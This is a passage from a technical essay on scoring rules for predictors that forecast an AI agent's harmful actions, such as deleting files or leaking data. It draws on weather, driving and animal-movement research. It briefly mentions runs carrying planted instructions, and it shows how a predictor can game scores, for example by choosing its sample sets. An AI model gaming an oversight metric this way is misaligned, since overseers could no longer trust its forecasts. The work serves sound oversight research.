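Conditional likelihood gives the honest, complacent and alarmist predictors the same score, because all three make deletion four times as likely as sending data out, and dividing by h removes everything else. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, find it remarkable that the score is insensitive to the region's total probability even though the evaluator has to compute that probability to use it. In their terms, the score is only *proportionally* locally proper, because any forecast whose probabilities for the harmful actions are a constant multiple of the true ones ties for the best score. By itself,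 the score is close to useless for oversight. It would suit an evaluator who already has a trusted estimate of how often harm happens and wants to know what kind to prepare for.

Conditional likelihood did rank the extremist last in Lerch and colleagues' simulation (0.093, against less than 0.001 for the perfect forecaster), because adding 2.5 also changes the forecast's shape within the tail. The alarmist's forecast has the right shape there, so conditional likelihood does not penalize it.

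Censored likelihood does separate the predictors. Holzmann and Klar show that it equals the conditional likelihood plus the ordinary log score for the two outcomes "harm" and "no harm". For the honest predictor, the conditional likelihood is 0.005 and the log score is 0.056. Censored likelihood is also *strictly locally proper*, Holzmann and Klar's term for a score on which a forecast can match the best expected penalty only by getting the probability of every harmful action right.

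They also show that the second part can be any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, not only the log score. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) mentions the Brier score as an option. A variant by Pelenis penalizes overstatement less, which reduces the alarmist's excess over the honest predictor from 0.643 to 0.454 and leaves the complacent predictor's excess at 0.036.

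Censoring prevents mistakes about harmless actions from affecting the result. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue. His friend Pam believes there are two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's expected log score is 0.116 nats worse than that of the true probabilities, while Jim's is 0.318 nats worse. Pam does better because she is right about the blue balls, which come up half the time, but Jim is right about the chance of winning, which Pam doubles. When the evaluator censors the outcomes by merging orange and blue, Jim's excess drops to zero and Pam's is 0.070.

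An agent predictor can be in Jim's position. Suppose a predictor gives deletion and sending out their true probabilities but has no idea whether the agent will finish or ask, so it puts 0.495 on each of those. Its excess under the ordinary log score is 0.385 nats, more than ten times the complacent predictor's 0.036, but its excess under censored likelihood is zero. If the forecast exists only to warn of harm, the censored ranking is the right one. Holzmann and Klar similarly argue that a forecast that is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere is as useful as one that is good everywhere. De Punder and colleagues concede that this position is strict, and that scores that use the other outcomes may have merits in some applications.

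Censoring makes the score ignore distinctions among harmless actions, but it does not change how heavily the score penalizes an overlooked risk relative to a false alarm. If the harmful set contains a single action, or the evaluator merges all harmful actions into one, then q(y) equals h whenever harm happens. The censored likelihood is then −log h after harm and −log(1 − h) otherwise, which is the previous section's log score for two outcomes. With two harmful actions, the complacent and alarmist predictors have the same excesses as under the ordinary log score, because both split the harmless probability correctly.

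De Punder and colleagues generalise the idea to other scores. The evaluator replaces every outcome outside the region with one placeholder, in both the forecast and the record of what happened, and then applies any strictly proper score to the shorter list. For the log score, this gives the censored likelihood. The censored score penalises mistakes in much the same way as the original. In the running example, a censored Brier score gives the complacent predictor an excess of only 0.00016, so it is nearly as insensitive to that mistake as the full Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) applies the same procedure to data that are already censored, because some survival times are known only to exceed the length of the study.

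The region must not depend on the forecast. De Punder and colleagues discuss a score that defines the region as the middle part of each forecaster's own distribution. When the true distribution is normal with variance 1, a forecast with variance one half can score better than the true distribution, because an overconfident forecaster also shrinks the region. For the same reason, an evaluator should not define "surprising actions" as those to which a predictor itself assigned low probability.

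### Making a missed harm cost more

It is possible to put a weight of 100 on harm and keep the score proper, if the evaluator rather than the forecaster does the distorting. A forecaster who believes q and faces a weighted log score would like to report probabilities proportional to w(z)q(z). The evaluator can ask for q, make that conversion for every predictor, and only then apply the weighted score:

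−w(y) log( w(y) q(y) / Σ w(z) q(z) ).

This conversion removes the forecaster's gain from exaggerating. De Punder and colleagues note that one can view conditional scores as weighted scores repaired in this way. When harmful actions have weight 1 and harmless ones weight 0, the formula reduces to the conditional likelihood, which has the blind spot. Giving every action some positive weight removes the blind spot, because the proportionality in Holzmann and Klar's theorem then applies to the whole list of actions. Since the probabilities must add up to one, only the true forecast achieves the best expected score.

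With weights of 100 and 1, the honest predictor's expected penalty is 2.18, the same as the alarmist got from the improper version by exaggerating. The complacent predictor's is 5.43, the alarmist's 5.39 and the flat predictor's 5.96. Putting the odds of harm a hundred times too low now adds about as much to the penalty as putting them a hundred times too high, whereas under the ordinary log score the alarmist's excess was 18 times the complacent predictor's. The two forecasts from the start of this section also get different penalties now, since for a true risk of 1%, the forecast of 6.3% has an excess of 0.78 and the forecast of 0.01% has an excess of 3.25.

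This seems to be the goal of people who want harmful actions to count for more. The weight sets how much one kind of error counts relative to the other, and equal weights give the ordinary log score. The drawback is that a few harmful runs, each with a large multiplier, will dominate the average, so whether predictors can be distinguished by this score in a test of realistic size is a separate question.

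*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023), an article on software for computing such scores, gives a practical reason to prefer positive weights. If a forecast gives the whole harmful set zero probability, h is zero and the conditional likelihood is undefined. Allen therefore recommends conditional scores only when all weights are positive or the events of interest are not rare. Predictors that sample 20 continuations would have this problem constantly. A positive weight on harmless actions keeps the formula defined, although the penalty is still infinite if the agent takes an action the forecast ruled out.

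Lerch and colleagues made a similar change in their simulation, replacing the weight that jumps from zero to one at 1.64 with one that rises smoothly. The perfect forecaster again came first under the conditional likelihood, with the extremist far behind.

### Harms of different sizes

Giving every harmful action a weight of 100 treats deleting a few files and leaking a customer database as equally bad. An evaluator who can rank harms by severity can instead use scores based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists use for quantities such as wind speed. The CRPS is the total, over all thresholds z, of the Brier penalty for the forecast probability that the quantity exceeds z. The *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan studied, multiplies the penalty at each threshold by a weight before adding the penalties up. The weight is often one above some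 level r and zero below it.

This weight applies to the thresholds, which are the same whatever the agent does. Each threshold defines a yes-or-no question that the forecaster answers in every case, including those where the agent does nothing harmful. The Brier penalty for each question is proper, and *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes that a weighted sum of proper scores is also proper.

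To apply this idea to an agent, the evaluator needs a damage figure for each action. If finishing and asking do no damage, deletion does 1 unit and sending data out does 10, the score has two parts. The Brier penalty for "any harm" counts once, because it covers the thresholds from 0 to 1, and the Brier penalty for "data sent out" counts nine times, because it covers those from 1 to 10. The honest predictor's expected score is 0.0279, the complacent predictor's is 0.0280 and the alarmist's is 0.359. The score now accounts for severity but, like the Brier score, it barely changes with differences between small probabilities. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem. With a weight only on thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster, who knew nothing about the individual case, scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

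Lerch and colleagues also describe a version that adds up two-outcome log penalties instead of Brier penalties. On the same damage scale, the honest predictor's penalty is 0.186 and the complacent one's is 0.287, which is more than 50% higher. An evaluator who cares about both severity and small probabilities should probably prefer the log version. Both versions need damage figures that people accept, and people will more easily agree that a leak is worse than a deletion than that it is ten times worse.

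When the region is everything above a level r, as with the harmful end of a damage scale, the threshold-weighted CRPS is also a censored score. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, prove that it equals the ordinary CRPS after all outcomes and forecast probability below r are moved up to r. It is not a censored score when the region is in the middle of the scale, because it still depends on how the forecast divides the probability outside the region between the two sides.

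### Weights on the situation

Outcome weights cause problems only because the forecaster doesn't know the weight when making the forecast. If the weight depends only on the situation before the action, the honest forecast is still the best one in every situation. In a situation x with weight w(x), the expected penalty is w(x) L(p, q), where p is the true distribution in that situation. Since w(x) is a fixed positive number by the time the forecaster chooses q, multiplying by it does not change which q minimizes the penalty.

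In the mixed batch from earlier, 20 of every 1,000 runs contain planted instructions, and half of those 20 end in harm. If the evaluator counts each of the 20 a hundred times, whether or not it ends in harm, the forecast that scores best for such a run is still a 50% chance of harm. If the evaluator gives that weight only to the runs that end in harm, the forecast that scores best is 99%.

An overseer can give more weight to runs in which the agent holds a production password, handles medical records or has just read an untrusted web page. The set of actions counted as harmful can also change with the situation, as long as the evaluator fixes it before the agent acts. For example, deleting files may be harmful in a bookkeeping job but the purpose of a clean-up job. In a study of stock returns, de Punder and colleagues updated what counted as a large loss every day, based on the previous 1,000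 days.

Two kinds of weight can be mistaken for situation weights. The first relies on a label such as "runs that led to an incident report", which depends on what the agent did and so brings back the forecaster's dilemma. The second is based on the predictor's own forecast. If runs that a predictor rates as risky count for more in its score, it can avoid the large penalties by rating fewer runs as risky. Lerch and colleagues approve of sorting cases by forecast to check calibration, but that check uses no weights.

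Situation weights cannot replace the graded score above, because they change only how much each run counts. Within a run, the underlying score still determines how heavily a missed harm is penalized relative to a false alarm.

### What training on weighted scores costs

Developers also train predictors by minimising a score, so an improper weight can distort the predictors themselves as well as their ranking. Wessel and colleagues tested this on forecasts of wind speed two days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They corrected the output of the Met Office's weather model by fitting a bell-shaped curve, cut off at zero, whose centre and width depended on the model's output and the season. They trained on 21 months of forecasts and tested on the next 15.

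Wessel and colleagues first multiplied the CRPS by a weight that grew with the observed wind speed, a scheme other researchers had proposed for forecasts without probabilities. On the windiest tenth of cases, the resulting forecasts had a CRPS 26% better than forecasts trained in the ordinary way. But they predicted strong winds far too often, and their Brier score for whether the wind would exceed the threshold was 18% worse. Wessel and colleagues add that oversampling extreme cases before training, a common remedy for unbalanced data, has a similar effect. A developer who fills a training set with harmful runs should therefore expect a predictor that forecasts harm too often, unless something later corrects the rates.

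Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which is proper, gave more modest results. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, forecasts of extremes improved on that score by about 1.3% on average and by up to 2.5% in one group of stations, but the ordinary CRPS over all wind speeds got 3.6% worse. The more forecasts improved in the tail, the worse they became in the body of the distribution.

This trade-off arose, even though the true distribution minimises both scores, because the fitted curve had only eight coefficients and could not match the truth everywhere. The choice of score therefore determined where it fit best. Wessel and colleagues reduced the trade-off by training on the sum of the ordinary CRPS and 20 times the threshold-weighted CRPS, which kept most of the improvement in the tail and reduced the overall loss from 3.6% to 1.6%. Averaging the forecasts of the two separately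 trained models also helped, and it lets the user change the balance without retraining.

A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve with eight coefficients, so improving its forecasts of harm might worsen its other forecasts less. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) moves toward more flexible models by training convolutional neural networks on weighted scores, and it also tunes the weight function.

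The shortage of examples may be harder to overcome. When Wessel and colleagues trained on single stations, the weighted score helped little, and it helped consistently only after they pooled many stations. The 90th-percentile threshold needed more stations than the 80th. In the running example, only one run in 100 ends in harm, so a training set of the same size would contain a tenth as many relevant cases as theirs did at the 90th percentile.

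## The view that sampled forecasts should be scored by distance

Weather centres routinely issue forecasts that consist only of samples. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and meteorologists call the resulting set of simulations an *ensemble*. The Swiss rainfall ensemble in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* has 21 members. The log score needs a probability density at the weather that occurred, and an ensemble doesn't supply one. The software that Allen describes estimates a density by smoothing the members, but Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, warn that such approximations work less well as the number of forecast quantities grows, and that the result depends heavily on the method. The usual alternative is to measure how far the members lie from what happened.

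A predictor that writes out continuations of an agent's run is in the same position. A distance-based score can use its samples directly and, unlike the log score, gives credit for near misses.

### Accuracy and spread

For a single number, such as wind speed or the damage done in a run, the usual choice is the CRPS. The previous section described it as a sum of Brier penalties over thresholds, but it can also be written in terms of distances. Let y be what happened, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

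CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average over draws. The first term measures accuracy, as the average distance between a sample and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, as half the average distance between two samples.

The *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced in 2007, extends this to outcomes with several coordinates:

ES = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

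Here ‖·‖ is straight-line distance and β is a number between 0 and 2, usually 1. The score is strictly proper. A *kernel score* generalizes this score by replacing the distance with any suitable measure D(x, y) of how different two outcomes are. The Brier score, the CRPS and the energy score are kernel scores.

The case of harm against no harm shows why the credit for spread is exactly half. Put the two outcomes at distance 1, and let p be the true probability of harm and q the forecast. The accuracy term averages p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and the credit for spread is q(1 − q). The difference is

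(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is the Brier score for harm from the first section. With no credit for spread, the best forecast of a 1% risk would be zero. With full credit instead of half, it would be 25.5%.

Kay, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *MOVEBENCH*, encountered the first of these problems when forecasting animal movements. Their benchmark contains 2.6 million GPS locations from more than 800 animals of 110 species, and the task is to forecast where an animal will be in an hour, 12 hours, a day or a week. When they scored forecasts by average distance alone, forecasting that the animal would stay where it was scored best. They therefore made the energy score their main metric. The energy score grows with the distances involved, so long-distance migrants would have dominated any average across species. To prevent this, they divided each study's score by the average distance its animals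 moved. An evaluator who averages over very different agent tasks would need a similar adjustment. On the adjusted score, most methods beat a simple random walk on later movements of animals from the training data, but not consistently on new animals.

Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proves a related result for chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids. The mean squared error of a sampled forecast is a constant, plus the squared gap between the forecast mean and the true mean, plus the forecast's variance, which always adds to the error. As the horizon lengthens and the starting point matters less, minimising this error increasingly pushes forecasts toward the long-run average with no spread. Training an agent predictor to make each continuation match what happened as closely as possible would similarly push it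 toward predicting a single typical run.

### Fair scores for small samples

With M samples, the obvious calculation is to treat them as the whole forecast and average the distances over all M² pairs. But M of those pairs compare a sample with itself and have distance zero, so the calculation understates the spread. The correction divides by the number of genuine pairs:

(1/M) Σ D(xᵢ, y) − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ D(xᵢ, xⱼ).

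The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different samples. Scores with this kind of correction are called *fair*, after Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014). Brolly notes that with two or more independent samples, the corrected score equals the true energy score on average.

The correction matters a great deal for rare harm. Without it, the expected score for harm is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/M.

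With 20 samples, the last term makes zero the best forecast whenever the true risk is below 2.5%. In the running example, where the risk is 1%, the honest predictor's expected score is 0.0104, which is worse than the 0.0100 for a predictor that never samples harm. After the correction, the honest predictor gets 0.0099 and ranks first again. This is an advantage over the log score, which with 20 samples and the standard correction usually ranked a perfect predictor below the one that never samples harm.

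For a yes-or-no outcome, the fair score is the share of pairs of samples in which both are wrong. If one of 20 sampled continuations contains harm and the agent behaves well, no pair contains two wrong samples, so the penalty is zero.

The correction assumes independent draws, so a predictor can cheat by choosing its samples as a set. A predictor that always includes exactly one harmful continuation in its set of 20 gets a penalty of 0 on harmless runs and 0.9 on harmful ones. Its average penalty is 0.0090, lower than the honest predictor's 0.0099, even though it uses no information about the individual run. The evaluator should therefore draw the samples independently and not accept a ready-made set.

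### What it costs to leave out a rare action

Fairness fixes the bias from small samples, but it leaves a more basic weakness. For any kernel score, the expected excess over the honest forecast is

E D(X, Y) − ½ E D(X, X′) − ½ E D(Y, Y′),

where X and X′ come from the forecast and Y and Y′ from the truth. Suppose there are only two modes, at distance D from each other, and the rarer one has true probability p and forecast probability q. The three parts are then D(p + q − 2pq), Dq(1 − q) and Dp(1 − p), and subtracting the last two from the first leaves

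D(q − p)².

The penalty for omitting a 1% mode is therefore 0.0001 times its distance. For a 0.1% mode at the same distance, the penalty is a hundred times smaller. Because the penalty is proportional to distance but to the square of probability, omitting a rare mode noticeably affects the average score only if the mode is very far away.

With more than two actions, the simplest choice is to put every pair of different actions at distance 1. If qᵧ is the probability of the action that happened, the accuracy term is 1 − qᵧ and the credit for spread is ½(1 − Σqᵢ²). The score is then

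½(1 − 2qᵧ + Σqᵢ²),

and the expression in brackets is the Brier score. An evaluator who uses the energy score without a meaningful distance is thus using half the Brier score, with the same near-indifference to small probabilities. A predictor that omits a 1% harm can make up the whole loss by being one percentage point more accurate about whether the agent finishes or asks.

Training on the energy score can teach a model to cover several modes when all of them are common. In *ESP*, Makabe, Kim and Matsushita (2026) used it to train robot controllers, drawing eight short action sequences for each example and comparing them with the demonstrated one and with each other. In a toy problem with two equally likely branches, 96.2% of the samples landed near one of the branches. The figure was 0.7% for a model trained on squared error, which pulls predictions toward the empty space between the branches.

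On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a standard method that needs ten network evaluations per action sequence instead of one. A version trained only on the closest of its eight samples reached 86.6%. These results provide little evidence about rare modes, though. The penalty for omitting a branch with probability one half is D/4, 2,500 times the penalty for omitting a 1% branch at the same distance.

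### Setting distances by severity

Because distance multiplies the penalty, an evaluator can make harmful actions count for more by placing them further from other actions. The damage scale in the previous section does this in one dimension.

A scheme that keeps all four actions apart gives each action a severity aᵢ and sets the distance between two different actions to aᵢ + aⱼ. The expected excess then reduces to

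Σ aᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)²,

a Brier score in which each action has its own multiplier. Severities of ½ for every action put all distances at 1. The table compares that choice with severities of ½ for finishing and asking, 10 for deleting and 100 for sending data out.

| Predictor | Equal distances | Excess | Distances by severity | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0909 | 0 | 0.365 | 0 |
| Complacent | 0.0910 | 0.00007 | 0.366 | 0.0011 |
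| Alarmist | 0.275 | 0.184 | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| Flat | 0.375 | 0.284 | 7.32 | 6.96 |

Severity multiplies the complacent predictor's and the alarmist's excesses by about 14. The complacent predictor's excess is still only 0.3% of the honest predictor's score, and the alarmist's is still about 2,500 times the complacent predictor's.

Whatever distance is chosen, the excess of a kernel score is quadratic in the forecast errors, so reversing the sign of every error leaves it the same. When the true risk of a harmful action is 1%, forecasts of 0% and 2% have the same excess if their errors on the other actions are also equal and opposite. An overseer can use distance to make a leak count more than a deletion, but not to make underestimating the risk of a leak count more than overestimating it. The overseer can do both with a log score that has weights on harmful actions and a conversion of the forecast.

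*Transformed kernel scores* give the evaluator more ways to build severity into the distance. The evaluator applies a function to the samples and the outcome before measuring the distance between them. If the function maps all harmless actions to one point, the score ignores differences among them, as the censored scores do. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* shows that a strictly proper score remains strictly proper after the transformation, provided the function never maps two different outcomes to the same point. A score that merges the harmless actions is no longer strictly proper, but it can still identify the right probability for every harmful action.

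The paper's motivating example is flooding, which can follow several days of moderate rain even when no single day is extreme. Similarly, an agent's reading a password file, compressing a folder and opening an outside connection may each be routine, but together they are a data leak. An evaluator could keep the distances between courses of action that contain all three steps and treat all the others as identical.

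The way uninteresting outcomes are merged can affect how well the score distinguishes forecasts. In one of the paper's simulations, a version of the score moved these outcomes to the nearest point on a boundary line instead of to a single point. It distinguished the two forecasts only slightly better than the unweighted score did, because differences among the uninteresting outcomes still dominated. The paper gives no general method for turning a weight into a transformation of outcomes with several coordinates, and leaves the choice to people who know the field.

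### Distances between tool calls and texts

Unlike wind speeds, tool calls have no natural measure of distance. Two commands that differ by one character can do very different amounts of damage. If the evaluator measures distance by wording, a predictor gets almost no penalty for confusing them.

A plausible distance can also make the score improper. The expected excess is −½ Σ eᵢeⱼDᵢⱼ over all pairs of actions, where eᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ is the forecast error on action i. These errors always add up to zero, and the score is proper only if the expected excess is never negative for such errors. Distances that meet this condition are called *conditionally negative definite*, and straight-line distance is one of them.

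Edit distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, can give a false forecast a better score than the honest one. Suppose an agent writes "a", "aba" or "bb", each with probability one third. These texts are all two edits apart, so the honest forecast has an expected score of ½ × 4/3, or 0.67. Now consider a forecast that gives "ab" and "ba" probability one half each. Both are one edit from each of the agent's three texts and two edits from each other, so this forecast scores 1 − ½, or 0.50. That score is lower, and therefore better, even though the forecast gives zero probability to every text the agent writes.

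A safer method is to convert each text into a list of numbers with an embedding model and use the straight-line distance between the lists. The score is then proper with any embedding model. But it can't distinguish texts that the model converts to the same list, and the model alone determines whether a dangerous command is far from a harmless one.

People often compare embeddings by cosine distance, which for vectors of length one is half the squared straight-line distance. Leban (2025) shows in *Energy-Tweedie* that with squared distances the energy score is still proper but checks only the mean of the forecast. Suppose four actions lie at the compass points of a circle, and the agent goes north or south with equal probability. A forecast that splits its probability equally between east and west has the same mean, so it gets the same expected score as the correct forecast. Using the unsquared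 straight-line distance avoids this.

For oversight, it would probably be better to define distance by an action's consequences, such as which files it changes, who receives data and whether anyone can undo it. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as lost files and a leaked password.

### Errors that barely change the score

Harm often depends on how steps combine, and critics of the energy score have focused most on how it handles these combinations. Suppose an agent reads a password file in 10% of runs and posts to an outside site in the same 10%. A predictor gets both rates right but treats the steps as independent, so it gives the combination a probability of 1% instead of 10%. If the four possible combinations are placed at the corners of a square of side 1, the predictor's expected energy score is 0.137, which is only 7.5%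 higher than the 0.127 expected for a forecast with the true probabilities. Its expected log score is twice that of the true forecast.

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, found gaps of a similar size for pairs of normally distributed quantities. They simulated 1,000 outcomes and scored forecasts with 1,000 draws each. When the correlation was perfect, a forecast that ignored it scored only about 7% worse than the true one. When the correlation was 0.8, ignoring it worsened the score by less than 4%, and forecasting a correlation of 0.4 worsened the score by less than 2%. The energy score was far more sensitive to errors in the mean.

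Ziel and Berk dispute the conclusion. The size of a gap between two forecasts' scores doesn't determine how easy it is to detect, because even a small gap is easy to detect if it is steady from case to case. They therefore used the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference between the scores with how much that difference varies. In their simulations, which revisited Pinson and Tastu's setting, the energy score detected errors in dependence about as well as other scores. For a stronger test, they propose scoring dependence separately from the individual quantities and multiplying the two results.

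The *variogram score* is another attempt to make scoring sensitive to dependence between coordinates. For each pair of coordinates, it takes the absolute difference between them, usually raised to a power such as ½, and compares the forecast's average for this quantity with the observed value. The penalty is the sum of the squared discrepancies. The score depends only on differences between coordinates, so adding the same amount to every coordinate of a forecast leaves it unchanged. If the coordinates were the damage done at each step of a run, a predictor could overstate every step by the same amount without worsening its score. The variogram score is therefore not strictly proper, although it is proper.

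Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, ran the broadest test. They built 19 kinds of forecast error and made each just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes, with a 5% false-positive rate. They then measured how often the CRPS, the energy score, the variogram score and a score that uses only means and covariances detected the same errors, using outcomes with between 16 and 4,096 coordinates.

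The CRPS and the energy score detected wrong means well, at average rates of roughly 75–85% at the best sample size. But when the forecast had fewer samples than coordinates, they detected such errors less than 20% of the time and would have needed about 300 outcomes to match the log score. The energy score detected errors in correlation at an average rate of between 11% and 27%.

All the alternatives to the log score failed on a missing mode. The outcomes in that test formed two equally common clusters, and the forecast was a single broad cluster with the same mean and covariance. Detection rates averaged between 7% and 10%, barely above the 5% expected from chance. The case that matters to an overseer is a forecast that leaves out a 1% mode. The test doesn't directly measure that case, because blurring two equal clusters into one is a different mistake, but the quadratic formula gives no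 reason to expect better results there. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) also reports an older criticism, that the energy score can't distinguish a good representation of a distribution from a very sparse one.

Marcotte and colleagues then treated a forecasting model fitted to solar power data as the truth and deliberately damaged its forecasts. No single alternative to the log score detected every kind of damage. Adding a constant to every value cut a simulated power company's profit by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this change, while the energy score detected it 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%. Breaking all the correlations cut profit by 2.3%, and the CRPS, which was averaged over coordinates, detected this no more often than chance.

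An embedding can easily have a thousand coordinates, far more than 20 continuations. This comparison may be too pessimistic if the agent's likely actions vary along only a few directions, but an evaluator would have to check whether they do. Marcotte and colleagues advise using many more samples and many more test outcomes than is customary. For one electricity dataset, researchers typically evaluate on seven of 5,790 time points. Drawing more samples from an agent predictor takes only computing time, but it improves detection only up to a limit. Beyond that, the evaluator needs more recorded runs.

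## The view that covering every plausible action is what matters

The log score and the energy score compare a whole forecast with one recorded outcome. Researchers who forecast the motion of cars and pedestrians usually let a predictor offer several futures and count only the error of the closest one, because the same past can lead to different futures. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car in a lane marked for going straight or turning left. If a predictor offers both paths and the car goes straight, averaging the two errors penalizes the left turn, although another driver might have turned. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for aircraft near San Francisco, where a plane may turn or fly on depending on a runway assignment that its past positions don't reveal.

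The argument also applies to agents. If the agent in the running example finishes its task, a predictor that also mentioned deletion has not made an error. An overseer who wants a list of things to guard against might reasonably check only whether the list included what the agent did.

### The metrics in driving benchmarks

Driving benchmarks use five main metrics of this kind.

- **minADE** takes the average distance between forecast and actual positions over all time steps, and keeps the smallest value among the k forecasts.
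- **minFDE** does the same with the final position only.
- **Miss rate** is the share of cases in which all k forecasts end too far from the actual endpoint, often more than 2 metres away.
- **Brier-minFDE** adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the closest forecast.
- **Mean average precision** sorts forecasts by confidence, counts those that land close enough as correct, and measures how many of the most confident ones are correct.

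The number of forecasts matters a great deal. Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues (2023), in *LMR*, tested three models on Argoverse 2, a large driving dataset. The best of them, LaneGCN, missed in 71.1% of cases with one forecast and in 25.9% with six. They also object to measuring a miss in a straight line, because a forecast within 2 metres of the truth may be in the oncoming lane. When they measured distance along the lane instead, the miss rate with six forecasts rose to 29.7%. (Others go further and score a forecast by the plan a vehicle makes with it.)

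None of the five metrics is strictly proper. The first three don't use probabilities, so they treat a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk on the same list the same way. What they reward depends on how the predictor produces its k forecasts.

Brier-minFDE adds a penalty that uses only the probability attached to the closest forecast. The added term is therefore a local score, and with more than two outcomes only the log score is both local and proper. Suppose a predictor lists all four actions of the running example and describes each exactly, so that minFDE is zero. The expected penalty is then Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)², which is 0.0934 for the honest predictor and 0.0918, a better score, for the complacent one. The report with the lowest expected penalty gives 91% to finishing, 9% to asking and exactly zero to both harmful actions. With only two actions, the added term is the ordinary Brier score, and reporting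 the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty.

Mean average precision uses only the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by 100 leaves the score unchanged. Waymo's motion-prediction benchmark also computes the precision separately for eight shapes of actual path, such as straight ahead or a left U-turn, and averages the results. This keeps common paths from dominating the score, but it makes each case's weight depend on its outcome. Suppose an evaluator used the same scheme with one group for harmful runs and one for harmless runs. A predictor that gave the same two-item forecast every time would earn the same score whether it ranked harm first or second, even if harm occurred in only 1% of runs.

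### A predictor made by hand

Kothari and Alahi (2022), in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, tested whether a low best-of-20 error requires any skill. They built a "uniform predictor" that is not trained on data and uses only a pedestrian's last velocity, with no information about anyone else in the scene. It produces 20 paths by combining five directions (straight on, and 25 or 50 degrees to either side) with four speeds (25%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the current speed).

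They compared it with trained models on ETH/UCY, a standard set of five pedestrian scenes, where the models receive 3.2 seconds of motion and forecast the next 4.8. The table averages the published figures over the five scenes. SGANv2 is their own model.

| Predictor | Final error, best of 20 | Final error, best of 3 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform predictor | 0.58 m | 1.24 m | 7.3% |
| Transformer | 0.68 m | 1.76 m | 8.7% |
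| STGAT | 0.74 m | 1.20 m | 6.1% |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.72 m | 1.12 m | 14.7% |
| SGANv2 | 0.72 m | 1.08 m | 2.8% |

The uniform predictor has the lowest average error with 20 forecasts. The last column gives the share of forecasts in which the pedestrian collides with a neighbour. Kothari and Alahi say this column shows that the uniform predictor is poor, but it does so only partly, because two of the trained models produce more collisions than the uniform predictor.

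They recommend three forecasts instead of 20, which drops the uniform predictor to fourth place. This is a sensible fix for predicting pedestrians, but it creates another problem for an overseer, because a list of three will rarely have room for an action that happens once in a hundred runs. Shortening the list shifts the advantage from predictors that spread their guesses widely to those that stick to common actions.

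The agent version of the uniform predictor would give the same list of 20 types of action, including the common types of harm, before every run. Its miss rate could be very low, but the overseer could not use it to decide which run to stop.

### Why the closest of N draws distorts the spread

Many predictors draw their forecasts from a learned distribution, and developers often train them on the error of the closest draw. Thiede and Brahma (2019) showed in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that, with many draws, the distribution that minimizes this error on average is approximately the square root of the true one, rescaled to add up to one.

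The proof divides a line into small bins. Let p be the true probability of a bin, and P the probability the predictor gives it. Of N draws, about NP land in the bin, so if the outcome falls there, its distance from the nearest draw is proportional to 1/(NP). The expected error is therefore proportional to

Σ p / (NP).

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one bin to another has no effect, so p/P² must be the same in every bin, which makes P proportional to √p. An extra draw shortens the distance to the nearest draw much more in a sparse bin than in a crowded one, so the predictor gains by moving draws to sparse bins.

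Thiede and Brahma then checked the result on 45 minutes of traffic from the I-80 motorway in California. They trained a model on the closest of 100 draws and raised its forecast densities to various powers to find which best fitted the recorded positions. The best power was 2.00, the power that undoes a square root. On held-out data, this correction improved the average log-likelihood by 0.20 to 0.38 nats across the three time steps. The correction worked less well for Social-GAN, a pedestrian model with a second training objective. The best powers were 2.50 and 1.63 at the first two time steps, and the correction failed from the third step on.

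Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, reach what looks like a different answer. They study simulators of one car following another, which researchers often tune by running the simulator N times and keeping the error of the closest run. For bell-shaped distributions with K independent coordinates, they show that the best spread approaches

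σ√(1 + 2/K)

as N grows, where σ is the true spread. That is 73% too wide when K is 1 but only 0.08% too wide when K is 1,200, a typical number of time steps in their recordings.

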